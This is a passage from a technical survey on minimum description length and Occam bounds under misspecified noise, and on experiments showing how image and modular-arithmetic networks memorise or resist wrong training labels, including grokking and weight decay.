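The Occam bound survives all this, because it assumes nothing about how the labels arise. A learner can therefore choose the hypothesis with the lowest bound instead of the shortest total description. This is a form of structural risk minimisation, a principle due to Vladimir Vapnik that balances training error against a penalty for complexity. Grünwald and Langford use the rule

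$$\text{minimise} \quad \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}}$$

and prove that its error approaches that of the best classifier for any source and any prior that gives every classifier some weight.

In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose the good classifier has a prior weight of 0.1. Its bound is then 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27. The lucky classifier has no training errors, but its 700-bit name gives a bound of 0.50. The two-part code counts bits in the name and bits in the corrections equally, whereas the bound counts bits in the name much more heavily.

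### The worst case for every penalty weight

Zhu and Srebro work out exactly how the largest error their learner can have in the limit depends on λ, the weight of the penalty on length. The learner considers only hypotheses that get at most half the training labels wrong. They take the maximum over all sources and priors for which some hypothesis with positive prior weight has error L*.

Their worst case needs no hard or easy examples. Each bad classifier simply errs on a fraction q of inputs, independently of the others. It fits all m labels with probability (1 − q)^m, so the first lucky one comes at about position (1 − q)^−m in the list, and its name takes about −m log₂(1 − q) bits. For q = 0.35 and 1,000 examples this is 621 bits, well below the 700 in Grünwald and Langford's design. The learner prefers the lucky classifier if

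$$-\lambda m \log_2(1-q) < m\,H(L^*).$$

Solving for q gives the worst limiting error when λ is between 0 and 1:

$$1 - 2^{-H(L^*)/\lambda}.$$

Zhu and Srebro prove that this is the worst case over all sources and priors. At λ = 1, the formula equals the general upper limit for the shortest program that fits noisy labels. When λ is below 1, the error can be worse than guessing. To guarantee an error below one half, λ has to exceed H(L*), which is about 0.47 when the best hypothesis is wrong a tenth of the time.

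When λ is above 1, a perfect fit is no longer the cheapest way for a bad classifier to win. The learner prefers one that has been only moderately lucky and has a shorter name. Zhu and Srebro's formula for this range simplifies to an equation for q:

$$-(\lambda-1)\log_2\!\left(q^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}} + (1-q)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}}\right) = H(L^*).$$

For λ = 2 and L* = 0.1, the solution is about 0.17. The winning classifier is wrong on about 17% of new examples but only about 4% of the training examples.

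The table gives the worst limiting error for two values of L*, calculated from these formulas. The first row and the last two rows are for weights that change as the number of examples m grows.

| Penalty weight λ | Best hypothesis has error 0.10 | Best hypothesis has error 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| tends to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 1 (standard MDL) | 0.28 | 0.39 |
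| 2 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| grows without limit, but more slowly than m/log m | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| grows in proportion to m, and exceeds 10m | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No fixed weight removes the problem completely, though a large one nearly does. A weight that grows with the data can remove it, because Zhu and Srebro show that the excess over L* is at most a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} + \lambda\,\frac{L(h^*) + \log_2 m}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{(\log_2 m)^3}{m}},$$

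where L(h*) is the length of the best hypothesis in bits. The multiple gets larger as L* approaches one half. Raising λ shrinks the first term, which comes from lucky classifiers, and increases the second, which comes from neglecting the data. The two balance when λ is roughly √m, and this is about the same trade-off as in structural risk minimisation.

With 1,000 examples, √m is about 32, so the lucky classifier's 621 bits count as nearly 20,000, while the good classifier's total rises only from about 725 to 830 if its prior weight is 0.1. Too heavy a penalty is also harmful. Zhu and Srebro give an example with two hypotheses, in which the worse one has a prior weight of 0.9 and the better one 0.1. Their names differ in length by about 3 bits, and multiplying this difference by 10m makes it outweigh all the evidence m labels can provide. What happens for multipliers between m/log m and 10m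 is not yet clear.

Standard MDL therefore fails because it counts a bit in the hypothesis as equal to a bit in the corrections, which is justified when the model is right but not in general. The preference for short hypotheses is not the cause, since strengthening it fixes the failure. When the noise may be uneven, the shortest total description of the data is the wrong target. A learner does better with a hypothesis short enough to have a good bound, even if the data then take more bits in total.

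These are worst cases over priors. A particular prior may do much better, as a general-purpose programming language does at a weight of 0.

A correct model also gives only a limited guarantee. If each label is the best hypothesis's answer with independent noise at the same rate on every input, the error of standard MDL converges to L* as the number of examples grows. But Zhu and Srebro point out that no fixed sample size guarantees an error close to L*, because the number of examples needed depends on the prior and the source. If an adversary can choose both after seeing the number of examples, the limiting error is above L* but at most 2L*(1 − L*).

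### Linear regression with easy points

Statisticians rarely work with infinite lists of classifiers with private features, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input variables. They used simulated data and did not prove that the failure is permanent.

The standard regression model assumes Gaussian noise of the same variance everywhere. In the main experiment, the true relationship used only four variables, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The learner could choose among models with 0 to 50 variables, or 0 to 100 in a second version, and had priors over the number of variables, the coefficients and the noise variance. When the model was correct, the noise had variance 1/40 at every point. When it was wrong, coin tosses made about half the points "easy", with every input variable and the output exactly zero.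 The other points had noise of variance 1/20, which kept the average at 1/40.

The learner could still represent the true relationship exactly, and the easy points lie exactly on it. Only the assumption of even noise was false. Averaged over 30 runs, the results were:

- With the correct model, Bayesian prediction did very well, and allowing 100 variables instead of 50 made no visible difference.
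- With the wrong model, the posterior favoured models with far too many variables. Up to about 100 examples, the squared error was about three times that of the best model available.
- The Bayesian learner recovered eventually, but needed many more examples when it could use 100 variables than when it could use 50.

Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables it would probably never recover. They admit that their design is deliberately unfavourable. If the easy points scatter slightly around zero, the effect is smaller but remains. Grünwald and Roos report that in 2016 Rianne de Heide also found the problem with MDL and Bayesian regression on some real-world datasets.

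### Better compression with worse predictions

The learner in this experiment compresses the data extremely well. For any single model with noise variance σ², the expected code length per example, in natural-logarithm units, is

$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

At a given σ², a shorter code therefore means a smaller squared error. But a Bayesian predicts with a weighted average of many models, and the formula does not apply to averages. An average can give a very narrow prediction at zero, where half the data lie, and a wide, inaccurate one elsewhere. No single model can do this, because each has the same noise variance everywhere. The average saves more bits at zero than it loses elsewhere.

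Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because the average compresses the data better than the best single model. In one run, the average was ahead by more than 30 natural-logarithm units, or about 43 bits, after about 90 examples. If the prior and the model were right, the chance of getting K units ahead of a model drawn from the prior would be at most e^(−K). For K = 30 this is about one in ten trillion, so a lead of this size is strong evidence that the prior or the model is wrong.

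Grünwald and Roos explain why the usual proofs that MDL finds the true distribution fail when the model does not contain it. These proofs rely on the fact that, except with tiny probability, no distribution in the model compresses the data many bits better than the true one. Without the true distribution, the best one in the model has to take its place in the proof, and others may then compress the data many bits better than it does.

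Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the predictions are for. Standard Bayesian prediction does well here if the aim is to give high probability to what happens, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend keeping it for that purpose. It fails if the aim is a small squared error or a reliable estimate of that error. A short prequential code guarantees good predictions only by the measure that defines the code length.

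### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the likelihood, the probability a model gives to the data, to a power η before combining it with the prior:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{likelihood}^{\,\eta} \times \text{prior}.$$

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Taking logarithms and dividing by η shows that the most probable hypothesis under this posterior is the one that MDL with penalty weight λ = 1/η would choose. The repair is therefore the same as Zhu and Srebro's, a heavier penalty on the hypothesis. In experiments, Bayesian neural networks often perform better with the opposite change, known as a cold posterior.

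The difficulty is to find η without knowing how the model is wrong. The obvious method is to choose the η that gives the shortest prequential code, but this rewards hypercompression and leads to values near 1. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm makes a small change to it:

1. Pick a set of candidate values. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each example, compute the posterior from the earlier ones.
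3. Draw a single model from that posterior, predict the next example with it, and record the expected code length over all possible draws.
4. Choose the η with the smallest total.

Each prediction uses a single model, so mixing several cannot help. If the posterior is concentrated on models that agree with one another, the total is almost the same as for the ordinary code, and SafeBayes gains little by reducing η. If the models disagree, the total is larger, and a smaller η usually does better.

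In an example with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4, equivalent to a penalty weight of 2.5, which is milder than the √100 = 10 of the worst-case analysis. In the main experiment, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. When half the points were easy, it needed about twice as many examples to reach a given error, which is as good as one could expect because the easy points carry almost no information.

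Grünwald and van Ommen tried several other common methods of choosing the number of variables, including cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from fitting. All had serious trouble with these data. Cross-validation did work for choosing η, provided it measured squared error rather than code length. Most changes of prior made no difference. One widely used prior did quite well at first but failed when the share of easy points rose.

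SafeBayes also helped in one case where the model was right and only the prior was wrong. In a regression that always included all 50 variables, the prior variance of the coefficients was about 1,000 times too large, and SafeBayes clearly beat standard Bayes. A badly chosen prior may add only a fixed number of bits to the code length, but with limited data those extra bits can still matter.

The theoretical support for SafeBayes is weaker than these results suggest. Grünwald proved in 2012 that it finds the best distribution in the model, but only if the probabilities that different hypotheses give to the same outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor. Gaussian regression violates this condition. The proof also applies only to an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that neither restriction is necessary.

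### The case for enlarging the model

A Bayesian can reply that all these examples misuse the method. Bayesian inference is a way to reason from assumptions, so if the noise is uneven, the assumptions should allow for that. On this view, the right response to misspecification is a larger model, and tampering with the likelihood only hides the mistake. The experiments partly support this reply, since standard Bayes did very well when the noise was even.

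Grünwald and Langford mention a case where enlarging the model prevents misspecification. Bayesian versions of decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves, usually give each leaf its own noise rate, so the set of all such trees includes every possible relationship between inputs and labels. However, this requires searching and learning from a much larger set of hypotheses. Their inconsistency proof uses classifiers that output only 0 or 1, and they concede that it may not apply to models with graded outputs, such as neural networks.

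Their main answer is that people who build classifiers often do not know how the noise arises, and even if they know that it is uneven, they cannot list all the ways it might depend on the input.

One could also enlarge the model by adding every mixture of the distributions already in it. Hypercompression then becomes impossible, because the averages that caused it now belong to the model. For Gaussian regression, however, the noise could then be any mixture of any number of Gaussians, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider clearly impractical. In classification, the enlarged model's posterior settles on the distribution closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Grünwald and Langford warn that this distribution may misclassify more new examples than the best of the original classifiers.

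## Experiments with wrong labels in image classification

None of these proofs covers training a realistic image classifier by gradient descent, so only experiments can show what such a network does with wrong labels. It might leave them unfitted, as standard MDL does when its model is correct, or it might memorise them all.

### Fitting labels that contain no pattern

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks with the same settings as for normal training. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached zero training error. On ImageNet, Inception V3, a large convolutional network, fitted 95.2% of about 1.2 million random labels from 1,000 categories. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and they started to fit them sooner than real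 photographs with random labels, perhaps because random images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

Regularisation did not stop most of these networks from fitting random labels. Inception still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels when trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks fitted random labels perfectly, and only AlexNet, an older convolutional network, did not.

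The same experiments showed that networks can predict well without explicit regularisation. Inception, trained on the true ImageNet labels with every explicit regulariser off, classified 59.8% of new images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Its accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher with the regularisers on. With data augmentation alone, which trains the network on cropped and recoloured copies of the images, it was 72.95%.

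Weight decay at ordinary strengths is therefore too mild a preference to rule out solutions whose descriptions are as long as the list of labels. This does not yet contradict the compression account. Under that account, a network may be able to fit noise, like Wilson's high-degree polynomial, provided that it finds a short solution when the data are structured.

### Compressed size with true and shuffled labels

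Lotfi and colleagues tested this by compressing networks trained on three versions of CIFAR-10: the original, one with shuffled pixels and one with shuffled labels. They used a convolutional network and a fully connected network, each with about 500,000 weights, and computed the error bound for a range of subspace sizes.

With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every subspace size. The networks could not fit the labels in small subspaces, and when the subspace was large enough to fit them, the compressed networks took more bits than the training labels. With shuffled pixels, the convolutional network became so much less compressible that its bound was worse than the fully connected network's.

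The 100% bounds were expected from the counting argument, so the informative result is the contrast with the true labels, on which the same architectures and procedure gave compressible solutions. However, the comparison covers only the two extremes. In practice, a training set is more likely to have a minority of wrong labels, and a network that fits it has to contain both a useful rule and the noise.

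### Patterns first, wrong labels later

Also in 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit noise. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured this sequence on MNIST. They trained a fully connected network with 669,706 weights for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), without weight decay or dropout. In most of their 89 main runs, they replaced a set fraction of the labels with randomly chosen wrong digits.

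The table gives averages over ten runs for each noise rate, in per cent. Test accuracy is measured against correct labels.

| Wrong training labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels reproduced at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6 | 109 | 98.5 | – |
| 20 | 97.3 | 6 | 85.5 | 97.9 |
| 40 | 96.5 | 5 | 65.9 | 98.0 |
| 60 | 94.8 | 4 | 43.0 | 97.4 |
| 80 | 86.3 | 3 | 20.0 | 96.2 |

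After five epochs, the network gave the correct digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images at a noise rate of 20%, and for 83% even at a rate of 80%. It reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. The average training loss over the first ten epochs separated wrong labels from correct ones almost perfectly. In a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, the mislabelled image had the higher loss at least 97.7% of the time. The network began to reproduce wrong labels after 10 to 12 epochs and was reproducing half of them by epochs 18 to 23, when test accuracy was already falling.

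The final error rates are 14.5%, 34.1%, 57.0% and 80.0%, close to the noise rates. Manoj and Srebro's shortest program also has an error equal to the noise rate when the training labels are flipped at random and the test labels are correct. The similarity is only suggestive, because their theorem covers two classes and these networks had not quite fitted every label. The nearest-neighbour rule would also have a similar error, so we cannot tell from the error rate how the network stores the noise.

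### Stopping before the noise

Training to the end lost between 12 and 66 percentage points of test accuracy compared with the best epoch, depending on the noise rate. A practitioner can avoid most of this loss without any correct labels. Label Wave, a rule by Suqin Yuan and colleagues, counts the training images whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next and stops training at the first minimum of that count. The better of the two versions that Baygorrea and Gomes highlight lost at most 1.1 points at noise rates from 20% to 80%. Stopping when accuracy peaked on 1,000 held-out images with equally noisy labels lost at most 2.0 points.

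A network whose training stops before it fits the wrong labels resembles the hypothesis that a two-part code with a penalty weight of 1 would select. Both capture the rule without fitting the wrong labels, which the code lists separately as corrections. Nobody measured the description length of the stopped networks, so they are known to resemble that hypothesis only in which labels they fit.

Mild weight decay was not an adequate substitute for stopping early. Training to the end lost an average of 39.5 points across the four noise rates with weight decay, compared with 40.3 points without it. Baygorrea and Gomes tried only one strength, so a stronger penalty might reduce the drop further.

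### Wider networks and the same noise

The harm from wrong labels also depends on the size of the network. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues described a pattern called deep double descent, in which test error falls as networks get larger, then rises, then falls again. In the usual explanation, the peak occurs near the size at which a network can only just fit all its training labels. Beyond the peak, larger networks still fit the wrong labels but predict better.

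Lotfi and colleagues reproduced the pattern by varying the width of an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a noise rate of 20%. Their error bound also worsened and then improved, but only when they fixed the size of the random subspace at 35,000 numbers, ten times as many as in their best CIFAR-10 result. They expect it to worsen again at still greater widths, so the bound reproduces only part of the pattern.

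### Signal and memorisation in the predictions

To find out how much of the noise a network's answers contain, Baygorrea and Gomes split the information in its predictions into three parts. Let X be a training image picked at random, Y its correct label, Ỹ the label it has in the training set, and Ŷ a label drawn from the probabilities the network predicts. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits that knowing A saves in describing B. Then

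$$I(\hat Y;X) = \underbrace{I(\hat Y;Y)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{I(\hat Y;\tilde Y\mid Y)}_{\text{memorisation}} + \underbrace{I(\hat Y;X\mid Y,\tilde Y)}_{\text{heterogeneity}}.$$

The signal term is the information the predictions contain about the correct digit. The memorisation term is the information they contain about the training label beyond the digit itself, as when the network answers differently for sevens labelled "2" and sevens labelled "4". The heterogeneity term covers the remaining differences in predictions between images that share both the correct digit and the training label.

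In the first epochs almost all the information was signal. The heterogeneity term then grew for a while, and the memorisation term rose as the network fitted the wrong labels. At a noise rate of 20%, the labels contain about 1.36 bits of noise per image, and after 200 epochs the memorisation term had reached about 1.27 bits per image, or roughly 76,000 bits for 60,000 images.

A description of the network has to contain about that much information, so the Occam penalty is at least 0.66. The network's error on new images was about 31% when their labels were equally noisy and 14.5% when they were correct. The bound is consistent with these results but much too loose to explain them.

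Baygorrea and Gomes also drew new noisy labels for the test images after training. At the end of training, the memorisation term was between 1.4% and 3.1% of its maximum on the test set, compared with 86% to 94% on the training set. The test value should be zero, because the network cannot contain information about labels drawn later, but estimates from finite samples tend to be slightly too high. Baygorrea and Gomes acknowledge that this part of the experiment only checks that the measurement works.

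The memorisation term also added little to simpler measures. Its value was close to a lower limit calculated from the network's accuracy on the correctly labelled and the mislabelled training images. Its main advantage is that chance matches do not inflate it. In one test, 40% of the labels were replaced by the next digit up. After one epoch, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled images their wrong label, but 19% would have been expected by chance, because it confused neighbouring digits whether or not an image was mislabelled. The memorisation term was then close to zero.

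Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses before completing the main runs. The results supported five, including the two about the memorisation term, and failed to support four. The failures mostly concerned a score called statistical complexity, which is low when predictions are completely uncertain or completely certain and higher in between. The score does not measure description length, so these failures are not evidence against the compression account. The tenth hypothesis was about networks that fit all their labels, which no network trained on noisy labels did in the main runs. In later runs with a different training method, the networks did fit all their labels, and the memorisation term reached its maximum or came very close.

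These results come from one architecture and two small datasets, MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST, with artificial noise that depends only on the correct class. Human annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous images. A network can learn the patterns in such mistakes, and the memorisation term would count this learning as memorisation.

### When every label is wrong

Replacing every label with a wrong digit does not have the same effect as assigning labels at random. In experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes, networks trained only on wrong labels classified 0.5% of new images correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Networks trained on labels drawn at random from all ten digits scored 10.1%.

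A label that is always wrong rules out one digit, so it contains log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits, of information about the correct digit. The network's predictions for new images contained about 0.13 bits. It recognised digits well enough to avoid the correct answer on almost every new image, and it also reproduced 96% of the wrong labels in its training data. When the training labels were fully random, the predictions contained less than 0.01 bits about the correct digit.

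The network would match about 11.1% of new labels that are wrong in the same way, which is as good as any predictor can do. Memorising the training labels did no harm by this measure because the choice among the other nine digits is unpredictable. Memorising is harmless in Manoj and Srebro's example with coin-flip labels for the same reason. Experimenters who want labels with no pattern at all should draw them from all the classes, so that some are correct by chance.

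### Twenty networks trained on the same random labels

If training always led to the single shortest solution, networks with different random starting weights would agree on new images. Attri and Guth (2026) tested whether such networks agree in *Memorization in image classification*. They trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels and 20 with random pixels in place of the photographs. Within each group, only the starting weights differed.

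With true labels, the networks largely agreed on new images. With random labels, they agreed on the training images but not on new ones, and their predictions on new images became more confident and more contradictory as training went on. In additional runs, across different starting weights, a network was equally likely to give a new image any of the ten labels. With random pixels, the networks disagreed about as much as if each had chosen its answers independently, and with random labels on real photographs they disagreed somewhat less.

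These networks would all give the same answer if they copied the label of the closest training image under some fixed measure of similarity, or if training always found one particular shortest solution. Their disagreement rules out both explanations. It does not show how long each solution is, because many different networks can have equally long descriptions. The disagreement is compatible with Harel and colleagues' assumption that training resembles a random draw from the networks that fit the data, but does not test it.

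Attri and Guth also varied the number of training images from 3,125 to 50,000 and used eight network widths. When they doubled the number of random labels, the width needed to fit them rose by roughly a third, so the network needed about 1.7 times as many weights. With true labels, the required width generally rose more slowly.

More surprisingly, the networks needed fewer passes through larger sets of random labels. For n images, the number of epochs needed to fit 95% of the labels was approximately

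$$t(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

With a constant batch size, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000.

Attri and Guth infer that the network does not memorise examples independently, although the labels have nothing in common. A simpler explanation may be that the network needs a fixed start-up period before it fits much of anything. Multiplying the formula by n gives an + b, the total number of times the network processes an image, and b could be the length of that period, about 75,000 images or 700 training steps. The larger the dataset, the less this period adds to the number of times the network processes each example. The similar values of b for all three tasks fit this explanation, but Attri and Guth did not identify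 the mechanism and trained only one network for each combination of settings.

### Penalising memorisation directly

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that whether reducing memorisation improves predictions depends on the data. If memorisation is just unnecessary description length, reducing it should improve predictions regardless of the data.

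Each training image had a random label in addition to its correct one. The main network learned only the correct labels. A small extra output layer, the random-label head, learned to predict the random label from the network's internal representation of each image. Because the head itself stores the random labels, its accuracy shows how well the representation distinguishes individual training images. This differs from training the main network to fit wrong labels, and the head's accuracy does not measure code length.

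On ImageNet, Becker and colleagues attached the head to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels. It failed to learn them when attached to a network with untrained weights, so the result depended on what the main network had learned. Heads attached after the first layer also predicted almost none of the random labels, and accuracy rose as heads were attached to deeper layers. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (which trains the network towards less confident answers) each lowered the head's accuracy.

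Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that changed the main network whenever the head succeeded. The penalty could reduce the head's accuracy to the level of guessing. The effect on predictions varied:

- On the full ImageNet dataset, accuracy on new images rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, although training accuracy fell.
- On smaller subsets of ImageNet, the penalty did not help, even though the heads were more accurate there.
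- With 10% to 40% wrong labels in ImageNet, it improved predictions substantially.
- On CIFAR-100, it made predictions worse even at low strengths, while training accuracy hardly changed. A vision transformer showed the same effect, so the difference from ImageNet was not due to the architecture.

As a check, they changed the random labels in every epoch, so that the head had nothing to memorise. The penalty then brought no improvement.

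Becker and colleagues suggest that suppressing image-specific features helps when there are many examples of each kind of image, because the remaining features are shared by the whole class. When examples are scarce, the training images may share features only by chance, and some correct examples are so rare that a network has to memorise them. The experiments on subsets of ImageNet support this explanation.

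When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty to only the last of the transformer's 12 layers, heads attached to several earlier layers became more accurate, which indicates that some of the memorisation had moved to those layers rather than disappearing. Applying the penalty to all 12 layers reduced the accuracy of every head but did not improve predictions.

### Long solutions and useful predictions

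With wrong labels, regularised training does not reliably find a solution with a short description. After six epochs of training at a noise rate of 20%, the MNIST network classified 97% of new digits correctly, and a list of corrections could have accounted for the wrong labels. With further training, the network instead memorised most of the noise and became less accurate. Mild weight decay did not prevent this loss of accuracy, but stopping early did, at least for the kinds of artificial noise tested here.

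Solutions without a short description can also predict fairly well. The same network still classified 85.5% of new digits correctly after memorising nearly all the wrong labels, though it had done much better before memorising them. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, where the labels were correct, removing image-specific features made predictions worse. This suggests the same, but Becker and colleagues did not measure how many bits those features take.

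None of these experiments produced a network that has a short description but predicts badly, because any network that fits tens of thousands of random labels has a long description.

A defender of the compression account can reply that the MNIST network may still combine a short part that produces its correct answers with a long list of stored exceptions. Image experiments cannot easily settle this, because nobody knows the shortest rule for recognising a digit or what that rule would look like inside a network.

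## Experiments with wrong labels in arithmetic tasks

Researchers know a very short rule for modular addition and what it looks like inside a network, unlike for digit recognition. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and a sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Experimenters train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

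The network receives each number as a separate symbol, and the input doesn't encode that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The simplest design has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron has a weight u_a for every possible first number a, a weight v_b for every second number b, and a weight w_c for every answer c. It adds u_a and v_b, applies a fixed function φ to the sum, and contributes w_c · φ(u_a + v_b) to the score of answer c. The network predicts the answer with the highest total score.

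### The rule as a set of waves

Andrey Gromov found weights that solve the task when φ squares its input. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, set out the calculation. Each neuron has a frequency k and two phases α and β, and with modulus P its weights are, up to a constant factor,

$$u_a = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{P} + \alpha\right), \quad v_b = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{P} + \beta\right), \quad w_c = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k c}{P} + \alpha + \beta\right).$$

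Squaring u_a + v_b produces, among other terms, a wave that depends on a + b. Multiplying this wave by w_c gives a term proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), in which the phases α and β cancel. All the other terms still contain the phases, so they average out in a wide network if the phases vary at random from neuron to neuron. The remaining waves have different frequencies and all peak together only when c is the correct answer.

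Trained networks develop weights close to these, even with other choices of φ. Periodic weights are therefore a sign that a neuron is contributing to the rule.

### Grokking and weight norm

A network trained on modular addition often fits every training label early in training while getting almost every new question wrong. If training continues much longer, its accuracy on new questions can rise abruptly to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this delayed rise and called it grokking. The training loss is already tiny before the rise, so a better fit to the labels can hardly explain it.

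In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change from memorising to generalising to weight decay. They describe the network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes the rule. Larger scores for the correct answers lower the training loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore gradually strengthens whichever circuit produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm. If that is the rule circuit and it forms more slowly than the memorising circuit, the network memorises first and generalises later.

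A memorising circuit needs more weight norm for every example added to the training set, while the rule already covers new examples. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising takes less norm and above which the rule does. The same follows from description length, because listing answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, per example, while the rule takes a fixed number of bits.

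Varma and colleagues tested this account on small transformers, the type of network used in language models:

- They trained some networks on random labels, so that only memorising was possible, and others on enough correct examples that the rule accounted for over 95% of the size of the scores. For a given score, the memorising networks needed more norm as the dataset grew, and the rule networks did not.
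- They took networks that had learned the rule from all 12,769 examples and continued training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other questions collapsed to almost zero. They call this "ungrokking".
- The size at which accuracy collapsed did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as they had predicted.
- Near the critical size, they looked for networks in which the two circuits were evenly matched. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with a delayed rise to only middling accuracy.

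The third result is also consistent with the two-part code. If two hypotheses both fit every label, multiplying their lengths by the same penalty weight cannot change which is shorter.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may similarly favour the rule circuit. Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how much the norm matters. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs that had a clear delay. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of equal width had similar norms when they generalised, although they generalised at different times.

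In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), however, networks trained on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay generalised while their norm kept rising. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that networks rescaled to a constant norm during training generalised quickly and consistently. It attributes this to the size of each training step relative to the weights, which weight decay increases by shrinking the weights. So although the norm often falls during grokking, grokking does not require it to.

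### Compressed size during training

Weight norm is only a rough guide to description length. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how far they could compress networks during training. They replaced each table of weights with a simpler approximation, rounded the remaining numbers and compressed the result with a standard program. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file without changing the training loss by more than 1. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from the standard program alone.

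In networks trained with the paper's own regulariser, compressed size rose as the network memorised the training set and fell as it began to answer new questions correctly. Without regularisation, the size stayed high and the networks never generalised. This is the most direct evidence from these tasks that a network's description can become shorter as its predictions improve.

The fall in size is partly a direct effect of the regulariser, which combined weight decay with random noise in the weights and a penalty on the complexity of each weight matrix. Weight decay alone produced less compressible networks. DeMoss and colleagues explain that small weights can still store information in their fine detail. When they compressed by rounding alone, they could not see the rise and fall in size in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay.

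None of their networks was small enough for a useful error bound. For addition, they trained on 20% of the questions, or about 2,550 examples, so the Occam bound would be useful only if the network could be described in less than about 7,400 bits (0.9 KB). All their training labels were correct, so the experiments do not show how compressed size changes when a network also has to store wrong labels.

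### Wrong labels under increasing weight decay

Doshi and colleagues replaced a fraction of the training labels with random ones. Their main network had 500 hidden neurons that square their input, and they trained it on arithmetic modulo 97 using full batches. They sorted the outcomes into phases by accuracy on new questions and on the training labels. The table gives the accuracy limits of each phase, in per cent, when 35% of the training labels are wrong.

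| Phase | Accuracy on new questions | Accuracy on the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90 | at least 90 |
| Partial inversion | at least 90 | 70 to 90 |
| Full inversion | at least 90 | below 70 |
| Memorisation | below 90 | at least 90 |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90 | below 90 |

"Inversion" means the network scores higher on new questions than on its training labels. In full inversion, it gives the correct answer even to training questions that had wrong labels.

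The training set contained half of all questions, and 35% of its labels were wrong. Without weight decay, the network was in coexistence, meaning that it fitted the wrong labels and still answered nearly every new question correctly. A weight decay setting of 5 led to partial inversion, and 15 led to full inversion. At 20, the network learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. Weight decay also reduced the number of examples the network needed to learn the rule, so some networks that would otherwise only have memorised moved into coexistence.

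Moderate dropout had a similar effect. A wide network can have several neurons with the same frequency, so it can still apply the rule when dropout switches some of them off, while memorised answers are more easily lost. Too much dropout led to confusion, in which the network learned neither the rule nor all the labels. In transformers and deeper networks, dropout mostly caused confusion, and only weight decay produced full inversion.

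Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found much the same sequence with 10% wrong labels and four strengths of weight decay. As the strength increased, the network went from learning the rule while also fitting the wrong labels, to learning the rule and ignoring the wrong labels, to learning nothing. Without weight decay, however, their network memorised everything and got every new question wrong. Doshi and colleagues' network learned the rule without weight decay, but it used a different activation function and loss.

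Raising the penalty weight in a two-part code has a similar effect. In these tasks, unlike in the MNIST experiments with mild weight decay, regularisation can remove nearly all the memorised noise without early stopping.

### Separate neurons for the rule and the noise

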